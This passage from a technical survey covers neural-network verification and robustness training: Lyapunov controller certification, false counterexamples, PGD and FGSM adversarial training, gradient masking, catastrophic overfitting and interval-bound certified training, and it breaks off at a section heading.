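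Niloy and colleagues trained controllers for a pendulum and a six-variable drone model, but without a formal proof. Some parameters in their equations, such as the wind force on the drone, change over time, and the region to certify depends on the worst case over all their values. Existing verifiers do not directly support this nested condition, so the counterexamples came from a gradient attack. After training, about 1% of the attack's samples still violated the decrease condition, yet all of the million simulated flights that started inside the estimated safe region reached the target. A controller can be stable even if its Lyapunov function V violates the condition, because a valid Lyapunov function is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

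### False counterexamples

FOSSIL 2.0 and LyZNet rely on the solver dReal, which can handle functions such as sines but works with a tolerance, δ. If dReal reports that no counterexample exists, the answer is reliable. Otherwise, it reports that a counterexample exists once the inequalities are loosened by δ, but the state it finds may satisfy the original condition.

For the system ẋ = −x with V = x², the derivative V̇ is −2x², so V decreases everywhere except at the target. With δ = 0.0002, however, any state where V̇ ≥ −0.0002 satisfies the loosened query, and this includes every state within 0.01 of the target. Users therefore exclude a small ball around the target from the query. A ball one tenth as wide would require a δ one hundredth as large.

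Computing V̇ at the returned state is an easy way to detect a false counterexample. But if the loop then discards the state, it has no proof and nothing new to train on. If it keeps the state and the loss has no margin, the loss there is already zero, so retraining changes nothing and the same state can come back. The margin of 0.1 from the cart example would be worse, because training would distort V, and perhaps the controller, to repair a violation that doesn't exist. At x = 0.01, V̇ is −0.0002, so V would have to be 500 times as steep to meet the margin.

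Hyperlyve avoids the problem by making V a ReLU network, which is linear within each region where the on-off pattern of its ReLUs stays the same. Hyperlyve lists all of these regions by crossing from each one into its neighbours. Within each region V is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. To check the decrease condition, it bounds V̇ on each region, where ∇V is constant and only the system's own equations are nonlinear. It splits regions where necessary until it has either a proof or an actual state that violates the condition.

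Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every region that fails, while most tools stop at the first. Early in training, Yarbrough and colleagues found 545 counterexamples for the robot arm in 136 seconds. Late in training only one remained, and it was much harder to find. The verifier α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds to find it, while Hyperlyve took 13. A search as long as α,β-CROWN's in every late round would make the loop impractical. Yarbrough and colleagues don't report the number of rounds, but a full check of the arm took over two minutes, so the 3,194 seconds in the table allow about 25 rounds at most.

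They argue that false counterexamples corrupt the training data, but their comparison can't show how much this matters because the tools also differ in their networks, their training and the regions they certify. A direct test would be to run the same loop twice, with false counterexamples mixed in for only one of the runs.

### Training on the verifier's bound as well

Li and colleagues write that training on counterexamples alone may produce a network that is hard to verify, and that it usually needs a carefully chosen starting point. Niloy and colleagues, for instance, first train their controller to imitate a standard linear one.

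Li and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Shi and colleagues in 2024, that adds the verifier's bound to the loss. Like ART in the previous section, the method bounds the worst violation on each box, trains to reduce those bounds, and splits the boxes that still fail. The bound comes from ordinary matrix operations, so training can follow its gradient with respect to the weights. Counterexamples stay in the loss as an extra safeguard.

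In the cart example, the final V̇ is negative throughout the box where x runs from 0.5 to 1 and v from −1 to −0.5, but plain interval bounds cannot prove it. Two rounds of splitting the box complete the proof, so there is no longer a reason for training to change weights that already meet the condition.

Li and colleagues report that, for a model of a drone flying in two dimensions, this training produced a network that could be verified five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples. Faster verification doesn't necessarily mean that the drone flies better.

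### The edge of the region, the target and the real machine

A certificate on a box does not cover every trajectory that starts in the box. In the cart example, a cart at x = 1 with v = 1 leaves the box immediately, and the proof does not cover what happens outside. The guarantee holds only for starting states whose level set of V lies entirely inside the box. For V = x² + xv + v², these states have V below 0.75 and fill about 68% of the box.

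Li and colleagues build this limit into the query. For a system that moves in steps, every state in the box must either have V at or above a chosen level, or lead to a next state that is still in the box and has V lower by a fixed fraction. For continuous motion, they also check that trajectories point inwards at the edge of the box wherever V is below the chosen level.

Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve certifies the whole box, and they count this as an advantage over tools that certify only a level set. But Hyperlyve tests only whether V is positive and decreasing, not whether trajectories leave the box. In the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo example, the box runs from −10 to 10, and a trajectory starting at (10, 10) leaves it immediately, with x₁ growing at a rate of 90. Solving the equations shows that x₁ reaches about 8,100 before it comes back. It comes back because this system is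 stable everywhere, which a certificate on the box can't establish. The claim to certify larger regions than rival tools is therefore too strong.

The proof also leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target. V̇ is zero at the target, so no upper bound over a box that contains it can be below zero. Hyperlyve excludes states within 10⁻⁶ of the target. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, the figure is about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL 2.0, 0.01 for LyZNet and, after rescaling, 0.1 for the two-stage method. The proof then shows that trajectories reach a small set around the target and stay there, though they might circle inside it forever. For a pendulum, a deviation of a tenth of a radian might matter, while a millionth hardly would. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) covers the excluded region by replacing the system near the target with a linear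 approximation, which standard methods can analyse, and uses the solver everywhere else.

The largest omission is the difference between the equations and the machine. Zhou and colleagues learn the equations from data and require V to satisfy its condition with room to spare. The extra margin must be at least

L_V · (e + ½(L₁ + L₂)·d)

where e is the largest error of the learned equations on a grid of test states, and d is the diagonal of one grid cell. L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the true and learned equations can change between grid points, and L_V does the same for V. With L_V = 2, e = 0.01, L₁ = L₂ = 1 and d = 0.02, the margin is 0.06. The calculation needs a value of L₁ for the true system, which they assume is known from physics. The margin also cannot hold at the target when there is no disturbance, because V is already zero there and cannot drop by another 0.06. A less accurate model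 therefore forces the proof to leave out a larger neighbourhood.

Hu and colleagues require their conditions to hold for every set of equations consistent with the noisy data, rather than relying on a single estimate. But they assume that the true equations are a combination of functions from a list chosen in advance.

These controllers were tested in simulation. Zhou and colleagues made the speed of a lead vehicle swing by 7 metres per second, once every 15 seconds. The swings grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next with the original controllers, but shrank slightly with the verified ones, where the largest factor was 0.993. Niloy and colleagues exposed a simulated drone to forces that changed up to 7.5 times as fast as its training had allowed for, and it still reached the target from all of a million starting states. That is encouraging evidence about conditions outside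 the specification, but the drone followed the same equations in training and testing. Those equations let the controller set the drone's tilt instantly, while a real drone takes time to tilt.

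## What happens when the counterexamples come from an attack that can miss some?

Most robust image classifiers are trained on counterexamples from an attack, as the controller in the drone experiment was. An attack needs only a few passes through the network, so it can run on every image at every training step.

### Adversarial training and the projected gradient attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

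min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the image, and L is the loss. The maximum in the brackets is the true worst-case loss over the allowed changes to one image. Minimizing over θ is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the worst version of each image.

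Training computes the gradient of the loss at the image the attack returned, then adjusts the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this step if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum loss. But ReLUs have kinks, so the loss isn't smooth everywhere, and the attack only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

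Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the neighbourhood of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
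5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Each step requires computing another gradient, so training takes roughly seven times as long as usual.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs much less computation because it takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the full ε. If the loss is linear throughout the neighbourhood, the gradient is the same everywhere and FGSM finds the exact worst case. If the loss curves, FGSM can overshoot a counterexample.

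FGSM can miss a counterexample that PGD finds, as it does on the V-shaped function from the discussion of counterexample loops. Let the margin be f(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.1, with the original input at x = 0 and ε = 1. The margin at 0 is 0.4 and decreases to the right, so FGSM jumps to x = 1, where the margin is 0.4 again. PGD, starting from 0 with steps of 0.25, reaches x = 0.5 on its second step and finds a margin of −0.1.

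PGD can fail in the same way. If retraining moves the bottom of the V to 0.375, PGD alternates between 0.25 and 0.5, both of which have a margin of 0.025, and never reaches the counterexample between them. Starting from a random point would usually reveal it, which is one reason for step 1.

A network's accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on its true accuracy within the radius. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. It scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in its training, and 45.8% when that attack ran for 20 steps.

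Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think stronger attacks would not lower the figure much further. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were almost equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that there could be isolated points with a much higher loss that such attacks rarely find.

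The designers of SoundnessBench hid counterexamples from attacks on purpose. Designers of defences have also done so by accident.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when counterexamples exist but a network's gradients do little to help an attack find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for it in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it.

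One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually changes none of these digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. The designers wrote a special attack for the encoding, trained a network against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within a radius of about 8/255.

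Athalye and colleagues attacked the network using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real encoding but computes gradients as if the encoding were a smooth function. BPDA cut the accuracy from 80% to 30%, which showed that the network had learned to resist a weak attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on plain PGD, without any encoding, kept 47% under attack.

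Another of the seven defences resizes and pads each image by a random amount before classifying it, so the gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the gradient for the next. The designers wrote that an attack covering many more of the choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

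In both these defences, the designers built in the obstacle themselves, so it didn't have to arise through training. Training against a weak attack did, however, make the reported figure for the thermometer network more misleading. The designers had little incentive to look for a better attack once their own had failed.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
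- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

The thermometer network showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Its accuracy fell to 67% on images made to fool a different network, compared with 80% under the direct attack.

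When Athalye and colleagues proposed the five signs, they said that the list did not cover every case of masking. Researchers still began to treat a network that shows none of the signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and also concluded that the five signs miss some cases.

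### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also produce masked gradients even when the designer doesn't intend it. Mądry and colleagues noticed that networks trained on FGSM with a large radius resisted FGSM but not PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

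| Training attack | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
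| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such network through training. It improved at first, and just before the collapse its accuracy was 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD dropped to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7%. The network now classified FGSM images about as easily as unmodified ones.

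The curvature of the loss had changed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it by the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, so a single step is reliable. A cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, so the gradient at the image is no guide to the rest of the neighbourhood. The average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. As in the V example, FGSM was now jumping to points where the loss was low, and training on those points did not push the network to remove the counterexamples elsewhere.

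They traced the cause in a small network with one layer and four filters, each of which scans the image for a small pattern. During training, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. A little noise then switched many ReLUs on or off, and each switch changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible in deep networks, so the detailed mechanism there is less certain.

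The remedy that takes the least compute is the random start, but researchers disagreed about why it helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it gives the network more varied examples, because FGSM without it produces only changes of exactly ε or zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD to changes of exactly ε. The resulting networks kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety made no difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and a gradient is more reliable over a short distance. In support of this, FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start, when they stopped both before any collapse.

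A random start only postpones the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was again zero at 10/255. Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

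Other remedies deal with the curvature or strengthen the attack:

- GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty to the loss when nearby gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at a radius of 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.
- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes switching to PGD for a few batches of images whenever the collapse begins. The network recovers, and may collapse and recover several times.
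- Using more steps throughout is the most expensive option. Two steps are not always enough, because networks trained on two-step PGD also collapsed at larger radii.
- Adding a verifier's bound to the loss can also prevent the collapse, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at radii of 2/255 and 4/255, even with plain FGSM. None of these remedies stops ordinary overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but slowly declines on new ones.

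Catastrophic overfitting is easy to detect, because running PGD on one small batch of images reveals it. Wong and colleagues used this test to decide when to stop training. A network that had overfitted to PGD would be much harder to recognise, since there may be no stronger attack to test it with.

### Measuring the true distance to a counterexample

For small networks, a complete verifier can show whether PGD training removes counterexamples or only makes them harder to find. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained two copies of a network with three hidden layers of 24 neurons to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, one normally and one with PGD. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network give that digit as its answer.

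The verifier, Reluplex, can tell whether such a change exists within a given distance. Carlini and colleagues started from a counterexample found by an attack and repeatedly narrowed the range of possible distances, until they knew the smallest one to within 0.001. Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the normal network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. Both searches finished in 35 cases, with these average distances, where 1 is the difference between black and white:

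| Network | Distance found by the attack | True smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.165 |

The nearest counterexample was on average 4.2 times as far away after adversarial training. This improvement is proved, so no future attack can undo it for those cases. The table also allows a direct test for overfitting. If training had merely hidden the counterexamples, the attack should overestimate the distance by more on the adversarially trained network. The true distance was about 12% shorter than the attack's estimate on the normal network and 11% shorter on the adversarially trained one. This attack differs from the PGD used in training, but it also follows gradients, so masking would probably have affected both.

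Some cases were worse than the averages. In 7 of the 35 comparisons, the nearest counterexample was closer after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%. For some images, the attack missed counterexamples 30% or 40% closer than the ones it found, and taking random steps before restarting it didn't help much. The tests also used only ten images and networks with 72 hidden neurons, so they give limited evidence about larger networks.

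Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a faster verifier to check a full set of MNIST test images. One adversarially trained network, with a radius of 0.1, misclassified 9.03% of the images under PGD, including those it already got wrong without an attack. The exact figure was 9.74%, so PGD had missed a counterexample for roughly one image in 140.

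A gap like this need not come from overfitting. Tjeng and colleagues also checked networks whose training used a verifier's bound instead of an attack, so they had no chance to adapt to PGD. The attack missed counterexamples there too, and it missed far more of them when the radius was large:

| Radius | Errors found by PGD | Exact error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
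| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

Exact checks also support one-step training when it avoids the collapse. Wong and colleagues trained one MNIST network on PGD and another on FGSM with a random start, both with a radius of 0.3. At a radius of 0.1, verified accuracy was 96.7% for the PGD network and 96.8% for the FGSM network, within a percentage point of their accuracy under attack. The verifier could not finish at the training radius of 0.3. Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest that attacks miss more counterexamples at that radius.

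Even a network with few counterexamples inside the specified set can have many just outside it. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) examined the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. Within that limit, the network kept about 89% accuracy under the best attacks. But attacks that instead limited the total (straight-line) distance or the number of altered pixels fooled it as easily as they fooled an undefended network.

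Mądry and colleagues had tested the network against changes measured by total distance and reported good resistance. The disagreement probably comes from gradient masking, because Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which relies on gradients, while Schott and colleagues also used attacks that need no gradients. Schott and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar protection within the 0.3 limit. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white already, so rounding undoes a change of 0.3. The network may have learned something close to this trick, which would explain both its robustness inside the specified set and its weakness outside it.

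### Which defences have held up?

Exact checks are infeasible for the largest robust classifiers, so researchers compare these networks using a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The website RobustBench ranks networks by the resulting robust accuracy. It also lists the best known estimate of each network's robust accuracy, which can be lower if someone has found a stronger attack on that network.

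Adversarial training has held up under this scrutiny better than any other method that comes without a proof. The best adversarially trained network on the CIFAR-10 list, published in 2024, correctly classifies 93.68% of unmodified images and 73.71% under AutoAttack with a radius of 8/255. The list includes no stronger attack on it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading network scores 75.22% on unmodified images and 42.67% under AutoAttack. A later attack reduced the second figure to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the CIFAR-10 list for this radius contained 98 networks, none published after 2024.

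Much of the progress since the 45.8% of 2017 came from scale. The leading CIFAR-10 network is very large and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues had already found that size matters, since their smallest networks gave every image the same label after training on PGD images. Even the leading network loses 20 percentage points of accuracy when an attack makes changes that people hardly notice.

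Newer defences have repeated the mistakes of 2018 on a smaller scale. MeanSparse (2024) modifies a finished, adversarially trained network by removing small variations in its internal signals. It raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted with BPDA, the technique that defeated thermometer encoding, lowered it to 73.10%. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 42.67% to 44.78% and then fell to 42.25%. The apparent gains disappeared, though the underlying networks remained about as robust as before. Language-model defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks have mostly lost their apparent gains too, once researchers designed new attacks for them.

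This makes the highest recent figure hard to judge. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius for a randomised network with no adversarial training. The test used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random choices, the technique that defeated the random resizing defence, so a simple failure of the 2018 kind is less likely. But MeanSparse also did well under AutoAttack, and only an attack written for its design showed that the improvement wasn't real.

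## What happens when the verifier's bound is itself the training loss?

Certified training replaces the attack in each training step with a verifier's bound on the worst output. Making a counterexample harder to find then doesn't reduce the loss, but training can improve a loose bound by changing the network in ways unrelated to robustness.

### How a bound becomes a loss

Training needs a loss with a gradient, which a verdict of "proved" or "not proved" doesn't provide. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes its bound with ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so the bound has a gradient.

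IBP describes each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. Its effect on the intervals is

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. For a ReLU, IBP converts the interval back to its two limits and applies the ReLU to each, which is correct because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises.

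At the end, IBP gives a lower bound mᵢ on the margin between the correct class and each wrong class i. The loss is

L_ver = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ))

This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with the worst-case margins in place of the actual ones.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tightened the bound at the last step by subtracting the class scores before bounding them. Suppose the correct class scores 2h + 0.1 and a wrong class scores h, where h lies between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 on the margin. Subtracting the formulas first gives a margin of h + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.

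The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two extra passes through the network. For a small network on the MNIST digits, one training epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with a seven-step PGD attack.

### A network bent to suit its verifier

The two-ReLU network that served to explain verification also shows what this loss does. Let one weight w scale both ReLUs:

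h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), f = w(h₁ − h₂) + 0.5

The original input is x = 0, and the property is the same as before. The interval for h₁, [0, 2], has centre 1 and radius 1, and the interval for h₂, [0, 1], has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The last layer has weights w and −w, so for positive w the centre of f is 0.5w + 0.5 and its radius is 1.5w. The lower bound on f is the centre minus the radius, which is 0.5 − w.

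| w | Interval lower bound | True range of f | L_ver | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | [0.5, 1.5] | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | [0.5, 0.9] | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 throughout | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Intervals can prove the property only if w is below 0.5, so training pushes w down, just as it would shrink the weight on h₂ in the earlier version of this example. At w = 0.4 the certificate is true, but the highest output has dropped from 1.5 to 0.9. Training continues past this point because L_ver keeps falling until w reaches 0, where the network ignores its input.

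Ordinary training pulls the other way, because a larger w raises the output at x = 0. Gowal and colleagues therefore mix the two losses:

L = κ·L_fit + (1 − κ)·L_ver

where L_fit is the loss on the unmodified image. In this example, equal weights still drive w to 0, and κ has to be about 0.62 for training to settle at w = 0.4. The right balance depends on how loose the bound is, which varies between networks and changes during training.

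### Bounds that track the input

A tighter bound would leave w alone. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deep networks on a bound that keeps track of how neurons depend on the input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero. Their relaxation replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with the triangle around it. The output may be any number that is at least 0, at least z, and at most

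u(z − l)/(u − l)

which is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph.

In the example, h₁ is exactly x + 1, because its input is never negative. The input of h₂ runs from −1 to 1, so h₂ is at most (x + 1)/2. So h₁ − h₂ is at least (x + 1)/2, which is never negative, and f is at least 0.5 for every positive w. This bound is exact and doesn't depend on w, so training on it doesn't push the weight down.

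Finding the lowest margin that the triangles allow is a linear program, but solving one for every image and every wrong class would make training far too slow. Wong and Kolter used the dual, a companion problem in which any solution that satisfies the constraints gives a valid lower bound on that margin, though not necessarily the tightest. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution.

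The method also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and finding them takes most of the computation. It requires one pass for each input pixel and one for each ReLU that could be either on or off. A small MNIST network took about five hours to train, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. With a radius of 0.1, the trained network's error rate was 4.11% under a PGD attack, and the bound proved that no attack could raise it above 5.82%. For an ordinarily trained network, the same bound could not rule out an error rate of 100%.

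### Training the verifier too

In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to help compute the bound faster. Their method lets neurons take values that break the first network's equations, and adds a term to the output for each broken equation.

In the example with w = 1, let h₂ be any number from 0 to 1, whatever x is, and add λ(h₂ − ReLU(x)) to f. The added term is zero whenever h₂ has its proper value. The minimum over all combinations of x and h₂ therefore includes every case that can really occur, and it can't be higher than the true minimum of 0.5. This is true for any λ, but some choices give much better bounds:

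| λ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 |

Setting λ = 0 reproduces the interval bound, and λ = 1 gives the exact answer. The second network takes the neuron values and the correct label as input and predicts good values of λ for each image. Dvijotham and colleagues trained it together with the classifier on a shared loss.

Training a checker alongside the network it checks cannot produce false certificates here, because a poor choice of λ makes the bound looser but still valid. The classifier can still adapt to whatever the second network bounds well, just as w adapted to intervals.

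### Back to intervals

Gowal and colleagues returned to plain intervals, which had been hard to train on because they become so wide. Müller and colleagues later measured this growth and found that a typical linear layer made the intervals 10 to 100 times wider. After several layers, the bounds in a network that hasn't yet adapted are too loose to guide training.

The solution was a gradual schedule. Training starts with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is the same as ordinary training. Then ε rises slowly to its target and κ falls to ½, so the network can adapt while the intervals are still narrow. Gowal and colleagues found the schedule for ε to be essential.

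The trained networks were well suited to interval bounds. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, interval bounds failed to certify 8.21% of the test images, and an exact solver that needs far more computation failed on 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the exact solver reduced the failure rate from 55.88% to 49.98%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that training on intervals alone still often diverged. They stabilised it with CROWN, a relaxation similar to Wong and Kolter's, which chooses the lower line for each ReLU separately to keep the relaxed region small. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses a quick interval pass for the hidden neurons and applies CROWN only to the final margins, of which there are few. It then averages the two results:

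m = (1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP

Both terms are valid lower bounds, so their weighted average is too. As β falls from 1 to 0, training shifts from the tighter bound to interval bounds.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a four-layer MNIST network using interval bounds with a radius of 0.3, then verified it in three ways. Interval bounds failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, CROWN failed on 65.26%, and Wong and Kolter's relaxation failed on 97.77%, although the last two methods are much tighter than interval bounds on most networks. The interval certificates are valid, so the true error rate within the radius is at most 10.68%. The network is therefore robust, but this is much easier to prove with the verifier used in training.

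CROWN's bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds, but a small network shows that they can be looser. Let f = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. A ReLU's output is never negative, so intervals give a lower bound of 1. If w is slightly above zero, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by the line x + w, which drops to w − 1 at x = −1. Its lower bound on f is then only w, which is close to zero.

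### Why the loosest bound trains best

This small network comes from Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), who wanted to explain in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* why intervals beat tighter bounds in training. They first measured how tight each bound was on an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way. Their score is the area under a curve showing the share of images the bound certifies at each radius, so a higher score means a tighter bound. They then trained a new network on each bound and certified it with the same bound at a radius of 0.3.

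| Bound | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous loss? | Low sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox, which uses intervals only for ReLUs that could be on or off | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, without the final switch to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

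Intervals gave the best result in five of six comparisons across four image datasets. In the sixth, which used one network for pictures of clothing, CROWN-IBP was ahead by 41.1% to 40.4%.

Jovanović and colleagues proved that with perfect optimisation, training with a bound that is always tighter could never give worse results. hBox is always tighter than intervals, but training with it still gave worse results. There are weights that would make better use of hBox, but gradient descent didn't find them. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss.

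A loss is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. In the small network above, CROWN uses the lower line 0 when w is just below zero, and its bound on f is 1. When w is just above zero, CROWN uses the line x + w, and the bound drops to almost 0, although the true minimum is 1 in both cases. The bound is flat just below zero, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the drop. One training step can move w above zero, and the gradient there may not move it back.

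Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues moved all the first-layer weights a distance δ along the gradient and tracked the bound. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ, because each later layer only adds, multiplies by fixed weights and applies ReLUs. The sloping lines in the other relaxations contain the fraction u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on δ, and each further layer nests these fractions deeper. For three linear layers of 100 neurons with ReLUs between them, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000, compared with degree 1 for intervals. That limit is a worst case, but such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

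The table alone can't establish the cause, because every bound except intervals has at least one of the two faults. Jovanović and colleagues got better evidence that continuity matters by loosening the interval bounds before each ReLU. One version widened both ends by a constant. Other versions widened them by an amount that jumped as the bounds moved but never exceeded that constant. With a constant of 2, the steady version reached 73.4% certified accuracy. The jumping versions reached 78.3% with the fewest jumps, 68.0% with jumps a hundred times as frequent, and 11.3% with jumps a thousand times as frequent, which is what a network gets by calling every digit a 1.

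The discontinuous versions were always tighter than the continuous one, so looseness can't explain the collapse. When the constant was 0.01, the jumps did no harm. Discontinuity can therefore ruin training, but only if the jumps are large and frequent enough. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker because it rests largely on Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the only one in the table that is continuous and still trains badly.

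The tighter bounds were hard to repair. Fixing CROWN's lower line removes one kind of jump but introduces another and loosens the bound. A further change makes the bound continuous but much looser. Both versions trained worse than CROWN itself, and none of the modifications beat intervals.

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the tighter relaxations restrict the weights too much. They trained one network with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method while gradually raising the radius. The second layer's weights never grew, and when the radius reached about 0.2, they began to shrink and the verified error began to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. Both explanations could be right, since shrinking the weights may be the poor solution that gradient descent finds when the loss is hard to optimize.

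### What interval training does to the weights

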